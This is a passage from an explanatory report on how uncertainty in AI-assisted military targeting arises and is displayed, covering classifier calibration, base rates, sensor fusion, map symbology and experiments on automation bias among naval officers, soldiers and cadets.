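Thresholds like the planning model's 0.80 make this worse because any label that passes then counts as certain. If all four steps worked this way and each only just passed, the chance that everything behind the recommendation was true would be 41%. People do this too. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, American analysts built new judgments on earlier ones and lost track of the uncertainty.

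The case for striking the vehicle depends on all four claims being true. The last claim, "preparing to fire", has a probability slightly above 66% on its own, because a friendly launcher might also be preparing to fire.

### Rare targets and calibrated scores

Suppose the classifier scans a whole province with 1,000 large vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. It flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. On average, that gives 9 correct alerts and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false ones. Only 9 of 58.5 alerts, or about 15%, are right, although "90% detection" may lead a commander to expect that most are. False alerts outnumber correct ones because there are 99 other vehicles for every launcher.

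The classifier is still useful because it narrows the search from 1,000 vehicles to fewer than 60, and only one of the roughly 940 vehicles it does not flag is a launcher. If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, a vehicle that both flag has a 77% chance of being a launcher. Running the classifier again on the same images leaves that probability at 15%.

A confidence score does not automatically solve this problem, because the score may be miscalibrated. To check a model's calibration, testers group its outputs by score and compare the scores in each group with how often the outputs are correct. If 200 shapes have scores near 0.87 and 174 turn out to be launchers, the scores match the frequency. If only 130 do, the frequency is 65% and the model is overconfident. The test needs many confirmed cases. With 200, chance alone shifts the measured frequency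 by about 2 percentage points, and with 20 by about 8. In a war, confirmed cases may be scarce because somebody has to establish what each vehicle was.

Engineers can correct a model that is consistently overconfident. One common method divides the raw scores z(i) by a constant before converting them into fractions. With a constant of 2, the launcher's 0.87 becomes 0.65, the lorry's 0.09 becomes 0.21 and the crane's 0.04 becomes 0.14. The order stays the same and the model recognises vehicles no better, but the fractions come closer to how often each label is actually correct.

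Even a successful test applies only to the mix of vehicles tested. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were launchers. The odds were then even, so a score of 0.87 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.87 / 0.13, or 6.7. In the province, where the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 99, the same score means a probability of only 6%. This is lower than the 15% for alerts in general because many alerts have higher scores. The correction is simple arithmetic, but it requires a rough idea of how many launchers there are, which comes from intelligence work rather than from the image.

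### A score has no date

The classifier assigned 0.87 to an image from 02:14. At 03:14 the number is still 0.87, because it describes the inference from the image and doesn't account for the image's age. If half of the launchers still at a stopping place in this area leave in each half hour, the chance that one is still at the farm after an hour is 0.87 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22%.

The claims behind the recommendation also go out of date at different rates. A vehicle that was a launcher at 02:14 is still a launcher an hour later, but its position may be useless after ten minutes, because at 40 kilometres an hour it could be almost 7 kilometres away. "Preparing to fire" may be out of date even sooner. A building's use can stay the same for decades and then change in a month, and staffs may not notice, as with the outdated database entry in the case of the school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. A target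 record therefore needs more than one date, because somebody may have updated the coordinates yesterday but last checked the building's use years ago.

Network delay makes a tracked aircraft's position less certain, and the relative loss can be greater with a more accurate sensor. *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes a radar that measures an aircraft's position every 2 seconds. If the network can pass on an update only every 12 seconds, users may have to extrapolate for 14 seconds. Compared with a 2-second delay, the region that contains the aircraft with 99% certainty is then about three times as large if the measurements are accurate to 1,200 feet, and about five times as large if they are accurate to 30 feet.

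### How engineers avoid double counting

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that systems should, where possible, exchange only what is new in each measurement, namely the difference between the measurement and the prediction, instead of sending whole estimates that already contain older information. If this is not enough, systems can use *covariance intersection*, a method of combining two estimates without knowing how their errors are related. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the formulas are:

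1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × (ω x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂/P₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software normally chooses the value that minimizes the combined error. Covariance intersection uses the same formulas as fusion of independent estimates, but its two weights add up to 1 instead of each being 1, so any information the estimates share counts only once.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives a simple example. Two estimates each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, the combined variance is 0.5, but if they are copies of each other, combining them adds no information. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1, the same as either estimate alone. The farm-road tracker could combine estimates with errors of 30 and 40 metres into one with an error of 24 metres only because the errors were independent. If nobody could establish that, covariance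 intersection would keep the 30-metre estimate.

Covariance intersection helps more when the estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor locates the launcher to within 10 metres east–west and 40 metres north–south, while another locates it to within 40 metres east–west and 10 metres north–south. Fusion that assumes independence gives an error of 9.7 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection, with ω = 0.5, gives a more cautious 13.7 metres, which is still much better than 40.

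Forsling and colleagues prove that covariance intersection never understates the error, whatever the correlation, provided that the original estimates do not understate theirs. It cannot correct an overconfident input, and it discards information if the sources are independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, prove that no method can do better for two estimates if their correlation is completely unknown, but the proof does not extend to three or more. Staffs usually know something about how their sources overlap, and Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe the use of such partial knowledge as an active area of research.

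Labels such as "launcher" have no variance, so the formulas do not apply to them directly. Software can apply the same idea by averaging the logarithms of the odds, with weights that add up to 1. Two copies of a 50% report then give 50%. However, the proof about variances does not cover this case.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends continually checking whether errors are as large as the system predicts. If a tracker reports an error of 9 metres but good measurements are repeatedly 30 metres from its estimate, engineers should look for a correlation, timing error or noise-model problem they have overlooked.

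### One reporter per track

Tactical data links use a simpler defence called *reporting responsibility*, the rule that normally only one of the units holding a track reports it. In one dimension, this has the same effect as covariance intersection, because the network keeps the better estimate without using the other to increase confidence in it.

The networks compare tracks using a number called *track quality*. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) explains the American rules. On the older Link 11, track quality runs from 0 to 7 and determines which unit reports. It depends on the sensor's accuracy, the time since the last sensor update, the object's speed, and how well the reporting unit knows its own position. On Link 16, it runs from 0 to 15. Each value stands for a range of positional accuracy, and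 15 requires accuracy better than 50 feet. A value of 0 means the track is not in real time. A ship that passes tracks between the two links has to match them with its own tracks and report only those it holds with higher quality, so that one aircraft does not appear twice.

Unlike a classifier's score, track quality reflects the age of the data. But it covers only position, so a track with a quality of 15 can still have the wrong identity. Staffs need a separate measure for identity.

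The rules also depend on software matching tracks correctly. Bath describes two ways this can fail. If the matching criteria are too strict, one aircraft becomes two tracks, and a ship may fire two salvos at it. If two aircraft fly close together, their tracks may swap detections. A "hostile" label that was correct a minute ago then stays on a track that now follows a friendly or civilian aircraft, and a missile fired at that track goes to the wrong aircraft. The position and the original identification were both right, but the observations that justified the label were of a different aircraft. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Data Network Operations* (2014), a joint track data coordinator looks for conflicts between tracks and helps units resolve them.

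Selecting one report can also remove information about where it came from. The Air Land Sea Application Center describes US Navy ships whose older combat systems needed software to translate Link 16 messages. The translation lost some content and precision. Operators also could not tell which link a message had originally come from, so they could not know whether two messages were independent.

### The case for a good summary

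Still, a commander may not need to see the observations. Statisticians call a summary *sufficient* if it preserves everything in the data that bears on the question. For the farm road, P(launcher | summary) would then equal P(launcher | all observations). If the summary also states that probability correctly, a commander who would strike only above 95% makes the same decision with the summary as with the whole video.

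Some summaries are sufficient, meaning they lose no information relevant to the estimate. The tracker in the farm-road case does not reuse old frames, because it needs only its latest estimate, the error of that estimate and the next measurement. If the vehicle moves as the tracker assumes and the errors are normally distributed with known sizes, the latest estimate and its error contain everything the earlier measurements can contribute to estimating the vehicle's position.

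Showing the observations may even do harm. A commander who reads "50%" and then watches the clip of a long, warm vehicle may count the clip as additional evidence and arrive at 90%, although the 50% already accounts for it. A trained analyst or a well-tested model may also judge a blurred shape better than a tired commander. On this view, staffs should work on improving the summary instead of sending the commander more material.

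The argument is correct, but it requires both calibration and sufficiency. A model that gives each of the province's 1,000 vehicles a 1% chance of being a launcher is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of them are launchers, but it is useless for finding those 10. Sufficiency also depends on the question. A score may capture everything in the video about the vehicle's type but leave out the family that parked a car beside the farmhouse.

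### When a summary is not enough

Even two perfect summaries may be impossible to combine. Suppose the prior probability of a launcher is 50%, and two calibrated models each give 87%. If the models used independent evidence, the combined probability is about 98%. If they used the same video in the same way, it is still 87%. The two numbers are identical in both cases, so a summary is sufficient for combining reports only if it includes its provenance, or at least states which observations it rests on.

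Calibration can also fail when a force moves to a new theatre. If only the proportion of launchers changes, the staff can correct the score with Bayes' rule, as in the province. If the vehicles themselves look different, for example because local lorries have long, hot exhausts, the old likelihood ratios no longer apply. The staff cannot calculate new ones from the scores alone, so someone has to go back to the images and establish what a sample of the vehicles really were. The certainty that language models state in words also has to be checked against verified cases, in a separate test.

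Enemy deception is a harder problem because the errors are no longer accidental. Suppose that 40 of the other vehicles in the province are now heated decoys and the classifier flags 90% of them, as it does real launchers. The staff gets 9 correct alerts, 36 alerts from decoys and 47.5 ordinary false alarms, so the share of correct alerts falls from 15% to just under 10%. The classifier's scores may look the same as they did last month. More infrared images of the same kind do not help, because their likelihood ratio between a launcher and a good decoy is close to 1. A decoy with a metal frame and a radio transmitter could fool several sensors at once, so even reports from different instruments would no longer be independent.

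Looking at the video may not expose a good decoy either. But an analyst who traces the alerts to the underlying observations can see that they all depend on heat alone, and can ask for a radar image or for someone to watch whether the vehicles ever move.

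## Display designs and the experiments that tested them

An analyst can trace an alert back to the infrared frames behind it only if the display provides access to them. Designers have proposed many ways to show what an output is based on, from a dashed line around a map symbol to a panel that lists the evidence against the machine's own assessment. Researchers have tested some of these designs with naval officers and soldiers, mostly in simulators.

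### Marks on the symbol

Military maps already have a mark for provisional identities. NATO's symbol standard APP-6 and its American counterpart MIL-STD-2525 draw a frame around each symbol, and the shape of the frame shows whose side the object is on. A hostile land unit has a diamond and a friendly one a rectangle. Recent versions give three identities a dashed outline:

- *Pending* means that nobody has evaluated the object yet. If somebody has evaluated it without being able to identify it, it is *unknown*, with a solid outline.
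- *Assumed friend* means that its behaviour, characteristics or origin suggest it is friendly.
- *Suspect* means that the same kinds of clue suggest it may be hostile.

If the staff marks the vehicle on the farm road as suspect, the dashed frame indicates doubt only about whether it belongs to the enemy. The launcher icon inside the frame looks the same whether an analyst measured the vehicle or a classifier scored it at 0.81. The frame also looks the same whether an analyst or a model judged the vehicle suspect. The standards include optional text fields around the symbol, including one for an Admiralty-code grade and one for a date and time, so a staff could put "F3" and "02:14" beside the launcher. Operators can hide these fields to reduce clutter on the map, leaving only the frame and icon.

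In *Visualization of Uncertainty*, a 2005 briefing from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Aleva and Schaffner complained that American military symbols could show up to ten kinds of information about an object but did very little to address uncertainty. They wanted a symbol that also showed where information came from, how old it was, whether models had filtered it, and what the filtering might have lost. In the symbols they describe, a dotted outline meant that an aircraft was expected or planned. An officer who remembers that meaning could read a dashed outline, used to mark an object as suspect, as a forecast.

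Adding more marks has a limit, which Aleva and Schaffner measured with information theory. They compare the symbols people were shown with the symbols people reported seeing, and calculate the information that got through:

T = H(shown) + H(reported) − H(shown, reported)

H is the entropy, a measure in bits of how varied the symbols are. The worked example has 107 readings of four symbols, of which 92 are correct. Four equally common symbols carry 2 bits, but the formula shows that readers receive only about 1.25. Readers who are right 86% of the time therefore lose more than a third of the information, because nobody knows which readings are wrong. In the pilot study of the standard symbols, the amount of information readers received tended to fall once a symbol showed more than four or five kinds of information. A symbol for a hostile launcher with a direction of movement, a grade and a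 time stamp is already at that limit.

One of the laboratory's experimental icons was an apple. Its colour showed the age of the data, a cloud showed conflicting data, and its skin was shiny for information from sensors and rough for information from a database. Few other designs distinguish observations from processed outputs on the symbol itself. The apple had no texture for a model's conclusions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's machine-generated label does mark those conclusions, but it applies to a whole product instead of to each object.

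A map can separate sensor data, processed outputs and model conclusions by putting them on different layers instead of marking each symbol. The US Navy built a layered map in its programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS), which it began after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes layers for terrain, roads, power grids and population density, which officers could switch on for particular missions. These layers sort information by subject, but layers could also sort it by origin. If a commander switched off a layer of model conclusions, a track marked as a red launcher would go back to being an unidentified track. Somebody could leave a layer off and forget it, so the screen would always need to show which layers are hidden.

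The Navy display also showed the age of each alert instead of the time it occurred, because officers wanted to know how old it was. An age such as "62 minutes old" is harder to overlook than a clock time such as "02:14", especially at the end of a night shift.

### The ambiguous fishing boat

A second group of designs lets the user see the data behind a conclusion. The simplest links the label to the source image, which requires the software to store the frame numbers with the label. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes more extensive designs in two worked cases. The paper is by HENSOLDT, a German manufacturer of military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. Both cases use drawn screens and invented scenarios, and no officers tried out the designs.

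In the maritime case, a submarine's periscope scans the horizon and software draws a box around each vessel, with its distance, class and confidence score. The software labels two vessels civilian but can't determine the class of the third, so it marks that vessel with a red box and a warning. The warning shows the scores for both candidate labels and the harm a wrong label could cause, to the submarine if the vessel is military or to civilians if it is not.

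The officer clicks to analyse the boat, and the software logs the click. The next screen has one column for the hypothesis that it is a fishing boat and another for the hypothesis that it is a military vessel. The boat's course and range trigger a collision rule in the first column and lead to a prediction of an attack in the second. The separation is useful because the officer can see that the measurements are the same in both columns and that the conclusion depends on how the boat is labelled.

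The two columns are in a panel on the right. Beside them, in the middle of the screen, are *explanation heatmaps*, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image raised the score for a label. The proposed method, RISE, treats the classifier as a sealed box. It hides random parts of the picture, runs the classifier on each masked copy, and repeats this many times. The heat at a point p is the average score of the copies in which p was visible:

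heat(p) = Σ sᵢ mᵢ(p) / Σ mᵢ(p)

Here sᵢ is the score of copy i, and mᵢ(p) is 1 if the point is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. If the "patrol boat" score averages 0.24 with the bow visible and 0.10 with it hidden, the bow appears bright. A patch of sea appears dim if the score averages 0.17 whether the patch is visible or hidden.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB ran these methods on a picture of a whaling ship. The classifier scored "training ship", which they treat as a civilian class, at 28% and "patrol boat" at 20%. The heatmaps showed that the rigging had raised the civilian score and a harpoon at the bow had raised the military score. In their scenario, the officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon, concludes that the ship is a fishing boat, and orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

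The officer solved the problem by looking at an observation. The heatmap showed where to look, but it holds information about the classifier rather than about the ship. More than half of the total raw score went to classes other than the two leaders, which suggests that the ship did not closely resemble anything in the model's training data. A display that showed only the two leading labels, with their scores rescaled to total 100%, would have read 58% to 42% and hidden that clue from the officer.

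The warning appears only when the model's scores are low or close together. A decoy that the classifier labels "launcher" at 0.97 would get no red box and no heatmap unless somebody asked for one. The designers also chose the whaling ship picture for the purpose. Heatmaps will not always highlight an object that an officer can name, and highlighting spread over half a hull would be of little help.

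### The camp-protection screen

In the second case, two events happen at once. An aircraft films several square kilometres around a military camp. Objects are tiny at this resolution, so software detects them by their movement and infers their type mainly from their estimated size. On a grey map, coloured tracks show a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching from the east. Pop-up windows next to the tracks show the live video. A separate panel shows the threat analysis, with bars for the features that contributed most to it, such as speed and direction.

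When the officer clicks on the eastern event, the confidence in "group of people" is high, but "playing" and "running" have similar scores and "digging" scores only slightly lower. Giving each claim its own number improves on the recommendation with one figure for four claims. The software also displays a message that the people are too far away and that more information is needed. The officer points two cameras at the events and sees children playing in the east and armed people on a truck in the south. The software recommends asking the local police to escort the children away. It recommends stronger measures for the truck, which has meanwhile turned towards the camp.

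The recommendations come from a rule engine, into which experts have already entered the rules of engagement and the camp's procedures. The engine applies these rules to labels from trained models, such as "armed" and "child", so the recommendations are also model-generated conclusions. The final screen overlays the labels, the explanation and the recommendation on the live video. This is convenient for an officer who has only seconds to decide, but it brings back the problem of a screenshot that mixes all three kinds of information.

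HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB require the officer to confirm every update with a click, and they count the log of clicks as evidence that the officer was aware of the updates. An investigator could tell from the log that an update was on the screen and that somebody clicked, but not whether the officer was aware of it, because busy officers may click just to stop the blinking.

Their third case replaces the panels with a chat window. An assistant reports that a hostile vehicle has stopped near a school and, when asked, answers that the vehicle is not an eligible target. A single such sentence combines the vehicle's position, its identification, a database entry for the school and an interpretation of the rules. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025), an exploratory design project, starts from a similar problem in language-model summaries, which have no settled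 visual conventions for showing uncertainty.

### Evidence for and against

The TADMUS display predates this work and used no machine learning. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison divide displays into two types in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. A *command display* tells the user what to do without giving reasons, as "Recommend strike" does, while a *status display* shows what is known about the situation. The Navy's designers chose mostly status displays. Officers had asked for raw data when deciding whether to engage, so the designers made it available on request for every contact.

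One panel, called the basis for assessment, listed the evidence for the current assessment of a track, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer had to make in order to accept it. It also listed what was unknown. For the launcher, it might look like this:

| For | Against | Assumptions | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, warm shape on infrared video | Crew unloading crates | Not a decoy | What is under the tarpaulin |
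| Launchers have used this road | Lorries also use it | Carries live missiles | Who owns the vehicle |

Each entry in the assumptions column is a question that staff might answer by using a second sensor or sending a scout. The panel could usually show more than one explanation for the same data. Hutchins and colleagues expected this to weaken people's habit of settling on an early hypothesis and then looking for confirmation. They cite earlier work in which Army intelligence analysts showed less of this bias when their displays explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy locations.

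The panel had two weaknesses that matter more with AI. It drew its explanations from a fixed list, so it could not show a milk tanker as a rival hypothesis if the tanker was not on the list. It also listed pieces of evidence without grouping them by origin, which makes it easy to count the same observation twice. A modern version would have to put everything that rests on one observation under a single heading.

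Another panel compared a contact with typical threats. When an officer moved the cursor over the entry for electronic emissions, a line appeared that identified the emitter as a Cyrano IV radar, associated it with an F-1 aircraft, and named the threat as an Exocet missile. Only the radar signal was an observation; the radar's type, the aircraft and the missile were successive inferences from it. The line was convenient because the officer no longer had to ask the electronic-warfare operator, but this also meant that nobody consulted the operator, who might have said that the match was poor.

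### Eight Navy teams in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested the display on eight expert teams, each built around a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in coastal waters, where many contacts appeared in a short time and a good number had ambiguous intentions. Every team played four scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added, and the order varied between teams.

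At set points in the scenarios, the experimenters asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks with the display early and midway through the scenarios. The difference disappeared late in the scenarios, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious to everyone. Teams with the display also took significantly more of the required defensive actions on time. They did not issue more warnings to other aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar, both of which are provocative.

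Teams using the new display also exchanged less sensor data by voice, and fewer of their requests for clarification concerned a contact's speed, altitude or electronic emissions. Questions about where a track was on the map did not decline, which makes sense because the display was not linked to the map.

These results support the display as a whole but don't show much about the evidence panel, because Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the panels separately. Observers found that officers looked at the display in 66% of the one-minute samples, mostly at its upper half, which showed the track summary, the track's history and the list of pre-planned responses. The evidence panel was in the lower half. Officers rated it as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time. They also thought it would help prevent attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but their opinion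 is weaker evidence than a count of errors. The new display was added to the existing ones, so some of the benefit may have come from having more information in view.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a follow-up plan that would have compared eight six-person teams using the standard simulator with eight that had both the display and about five and a half hours of training. A better score in the second group could have come from either the display or the training. Only five pilot teams had the display without the training, too few to separate the two effects with much certainty.

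### Does visible uncertainty make people more accurate?

Newer experiments isolate single design features, and their results on accuracy are mixed. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, blurred or blended the icons of radar contacts so that an uncertain contact looked less distinctly hostile or friendly. In the first study, participants could sort and rank the icons by uncertainty. In the second, they decided whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were hostile or friendly, using one of three displays: sharp icons with probabilities, blurred icons with probabilities, or blurred icons alone. Blurred icons without probabilities led to better performance on some measures and equal performance on the rest, which fits the finding that symbols overload people quickly. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing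 Uncertainty*, relate this to similar improvements in a task of locating submarines, and point out that both tasks were spatial. It is less clear how blurring could show uncertainty about a non-spatial conclusion, such as that a contact is "preparing to fire".

The layout of the information also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) reports an experiment with a map application called the Tactical Awareness Kit, in which target-recognition software had labelled objects. One version printed the probabilities of each object's possible identities in a label beside it. Another showed a dot and revealed the probabilities when the user moved the cursor over it. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points to test what users understood. Situational awareness was highest with the printed labels, which showed the uncertainty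 without an extra step. The sample was small, but the result suggests a risk in any design that keeps the source one click away, because people under pressure may not click.

In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, participants chose helicopter landing sites in mountains, and neither time pressure nor showing uncertainty on the map affected their accuracy.

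Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 75 or 50 metres away, and the soldier had to use the camouflage pattern to judge whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some patterns blended the two sides' camouflage. Soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian. In one condition the software only drew a box around the figure. In the other two it also showed an estimate of the threat, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. An estimate of 75% filled three-quarters of the bar or eight dots. The estimate updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

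Soldiers made mistakes about 40% of the time with figures that started far away and 30% with nearer ones. Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. They had predicted that the threat estimates would reduce errors, and that the dots would reduce them most.

### Changes in caution

The kind of error did change. With unblended camouflage and only a box, the soldiers were careful about calling someone an enemy. For distant figures, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, which were designed to convey uncertainty, this caution disappeared, and the error rates were 33% and 37%. These estimates are rough. The 95% intervals for the "enemy" error rates are 6–34% with the box and 20–47% with the dots. The soldiers remained cautious about nearer figures, which they could see well. Gardony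 and colleagues conclude that the soldiers trusted the display more when they could see less well themselves.

A similar shift appears in an air-defence experiment by Riveiro and colleagues (2014), *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*. Expert operators had a few minutes to identify objects from uncertain sensor data. Showing them the uncertainty did not change their overall performance, but when they saw it they needed fewer attempts before making a final identification. They also labelled more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority, as if preparing for the worst case.

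"Caution" therefore has two opposite meanings. For an air-defence crew, it may mean treating a doubtful aircraft as a threat, while for the people in that aircraft it would mean holding fire. A display can make operators more cautious in the first sense and more dangerous in the second, and a single accuracy figure hides this. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which gives one measure for how well people tell friend from foe, and another, called response bias, for how much evidence they demand before they answer "foe". The best threshold depends on how common enemies are and on what each mistake costs. It is right to engage only if:

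P(evidence | foe) / P(evidence | friend) > [P(friend) / P(foe)] × [cost of hitting a friend / cost of missing a foe]

Knowing how reliable an identification aid is helps people decide how much visual evidence to require before firing. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 participants a simulated combat-identification aid that interrogates a target's transponder. If no friendly signal comes back, the aid displays "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. If eight in ten unknowns are enemies, the odds that the target is an enemy are 4 to 1 before the shooter looks at it. If six in ten are, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and the shooter should require stronger visual evidence. Half the participants were told how reliable the aid was, and their response bias followed its actual reliability more closely than that of the others. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson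 (2011) later varied where the display showed the reliability information. People relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was integrated with the target's identity than when it was shown separately.

These two experiments support showing a reliability figure that describes how often the aid is right, which testers can measure. A classifier's score of 0.87 looks like the same kind of figure, but without calibration it doesn't measure how often the classifier is right.

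### Explanations and the user's own confidence

Two experiments from 2026 found little sign that explanations make people more confident. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that first name the features they recognise in an image and then derive a label from them. Participants rated their confidence in their classifications from 0 to 6, and the type of AI support made no significant difference (p = 0.59). In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.69 with AI advice alone and 5.75 when the advice had explanations. Only 16 people used the version without explanations. Among them, the most confident accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions, so high confidence did not necessarily mean that the AI had persuaded the user.

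Earlier findings are also mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites one study in which high uncertainty about a model's inputs significantly lowered users' confidence and trust, and another in which confidence percentages had limited effects once users also knew the model's accuracy.

Unchanged confidence is a good result only if the AI was right, so it is hard to interpret by itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a design that can distinguish good results from bad ones. Participants check factual claims with an AI whose verdict is sometimes wrong and whose stated certainty varies between high and low. Different groups get an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. Participants must click on boxes to see the evidence, which disappears when time runs out. They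 then state whether they relied on the verdict, the certainty, the explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. An experiment on the launcher could copy this design almost exactly, with video clips in the boxes. The critical group would be participants who saw a wrong label with a high score, and the main measure would be how many of them opened the video.

### Time, and the distance to a headquarters

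There is little evidence on how these displays affect the time people take. The Navy teams talked less with their new display, and the air-defence operators took no longer when they saw the uncertainty. In the virtual-reality experiment, a programming error delayed the responses to distant figures by about a second, so Gardony and colleagues left out response times. None of these results include the time needed to open the sources. If an analyst spends two minutes on the video behind each of the province's 58 or so alerts, checking them all takes nearly two hours. The analyst could check six alerts in the twelve minutes that the planning model allowed for the farm.

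Laboratory decisions are also much faster and simpler than those in a headquarters. In the virtual-reality task, soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets and the public, gives participants 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people see only how confident an AI is in its answer about a number of dots, and judge whether the answer is right. The session takes about nine minutes. Such tasks may represent a soldier at a checkpoint fairly well. A targeting staff has more time, but it has to combine many reports, argue about them and pass a summary to its superiors.

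Another difference is the share of real enemies, which was about half of the figures in the virtual-reality task. For distant figures in clear camouflage, 82% of "enemy" answers were right with the box alone and 67% with the dots. If friends outnumbered enemies ten to one and the soldiers kept answering in the same way, those percentages would fall to about 31% and 17%. Soldiers would probably adjust once they noticed how rare enemies were, but they have no reason to in an experiment where half of all targets are hostile.

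The TADMUS experiments came closest to real work, with experienced officers in their own roles handling ambiguous contacts as part of a team. But the commanding officer saw the display directly, whereas an army commander often gets a slide that somebody else made from the display. None of these experiments tested whether the dashes, heatmaps and evidence columns are carried over to the slide. The military experiments also didn't ask participants which items on the screen a sensor had recorded and which ones software had inferred. Researchers could test this cheaply by freezing the picture during an exercise, as the Tactical Awareness Kit researchers did, and asking the staff to sort the items into those two groups.

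## Experiments on how far soldiers and officers follow machine advice

Staff officers who can tell a model's label from a camera's recording may still act on the label without checking it, or reject a label that is right. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. It can lead to an error of commission, in which somebody acts on bad advice, such as striking a milk tanker because software labelled it a launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which somebody overlooks a real launcher because the software raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when the machine has the better record.

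### How an experiment separates bias from aversion

An analyst who agrees with a classifier may have deferred to it or may have identified the launcher independently. Experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the machine's advice, some of which is deliberately wrong, and then let them change their answer. Participants show automation bias when they switch from a right answer to wrong advice, and algorithm aversion when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. Rounds in which the advice matches the first answer reveal little, because participants have no reason to switch.

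Either rate can mislead by itself. People who never change an answer never follow bad advice, but they get nothing out of good advice either. To do well on both counts, participants need some way of telling good advice from bad, such as a second look at the picture. If they have none, the machine's record should decide. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability q in a choice between two answers. Then:

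P(machine right, person wrong) − P(person right, machine wrong) = q − p

When a person and a machine disagree, the person should switch to the machine's answer if the machine is right more often, even if both tend to make the same mistakes. An analyst who is right 70% of the time and always overrules a classifier that is right 90% of the time will still be right only 70% of the time. Accepting advice unchecked can therefore be the best policy available, and it counts as bias only when people rely on the machine more than its reliability justifies.

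### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* applies this design to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course on international relations emailed 529 cadets, of whom 236 completed the survey. It took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

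Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, and parts of each aircraft were hidden. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be missing entirely. After their first answer, participants saw a message with the verdict of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The message described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in training. Participants then confirmed or changed their answer. In a further condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

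To measure bias and aversion, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
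| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rows on wrong advice describe the same behaviour. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), but the advice was wrong in only about half of the 516, so they switched in about 8% of the rounds where it was wrong. The adjusted figures also allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Their 95% intervals, 4–12% for cadets and 15–21% for the public, do not overlap, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

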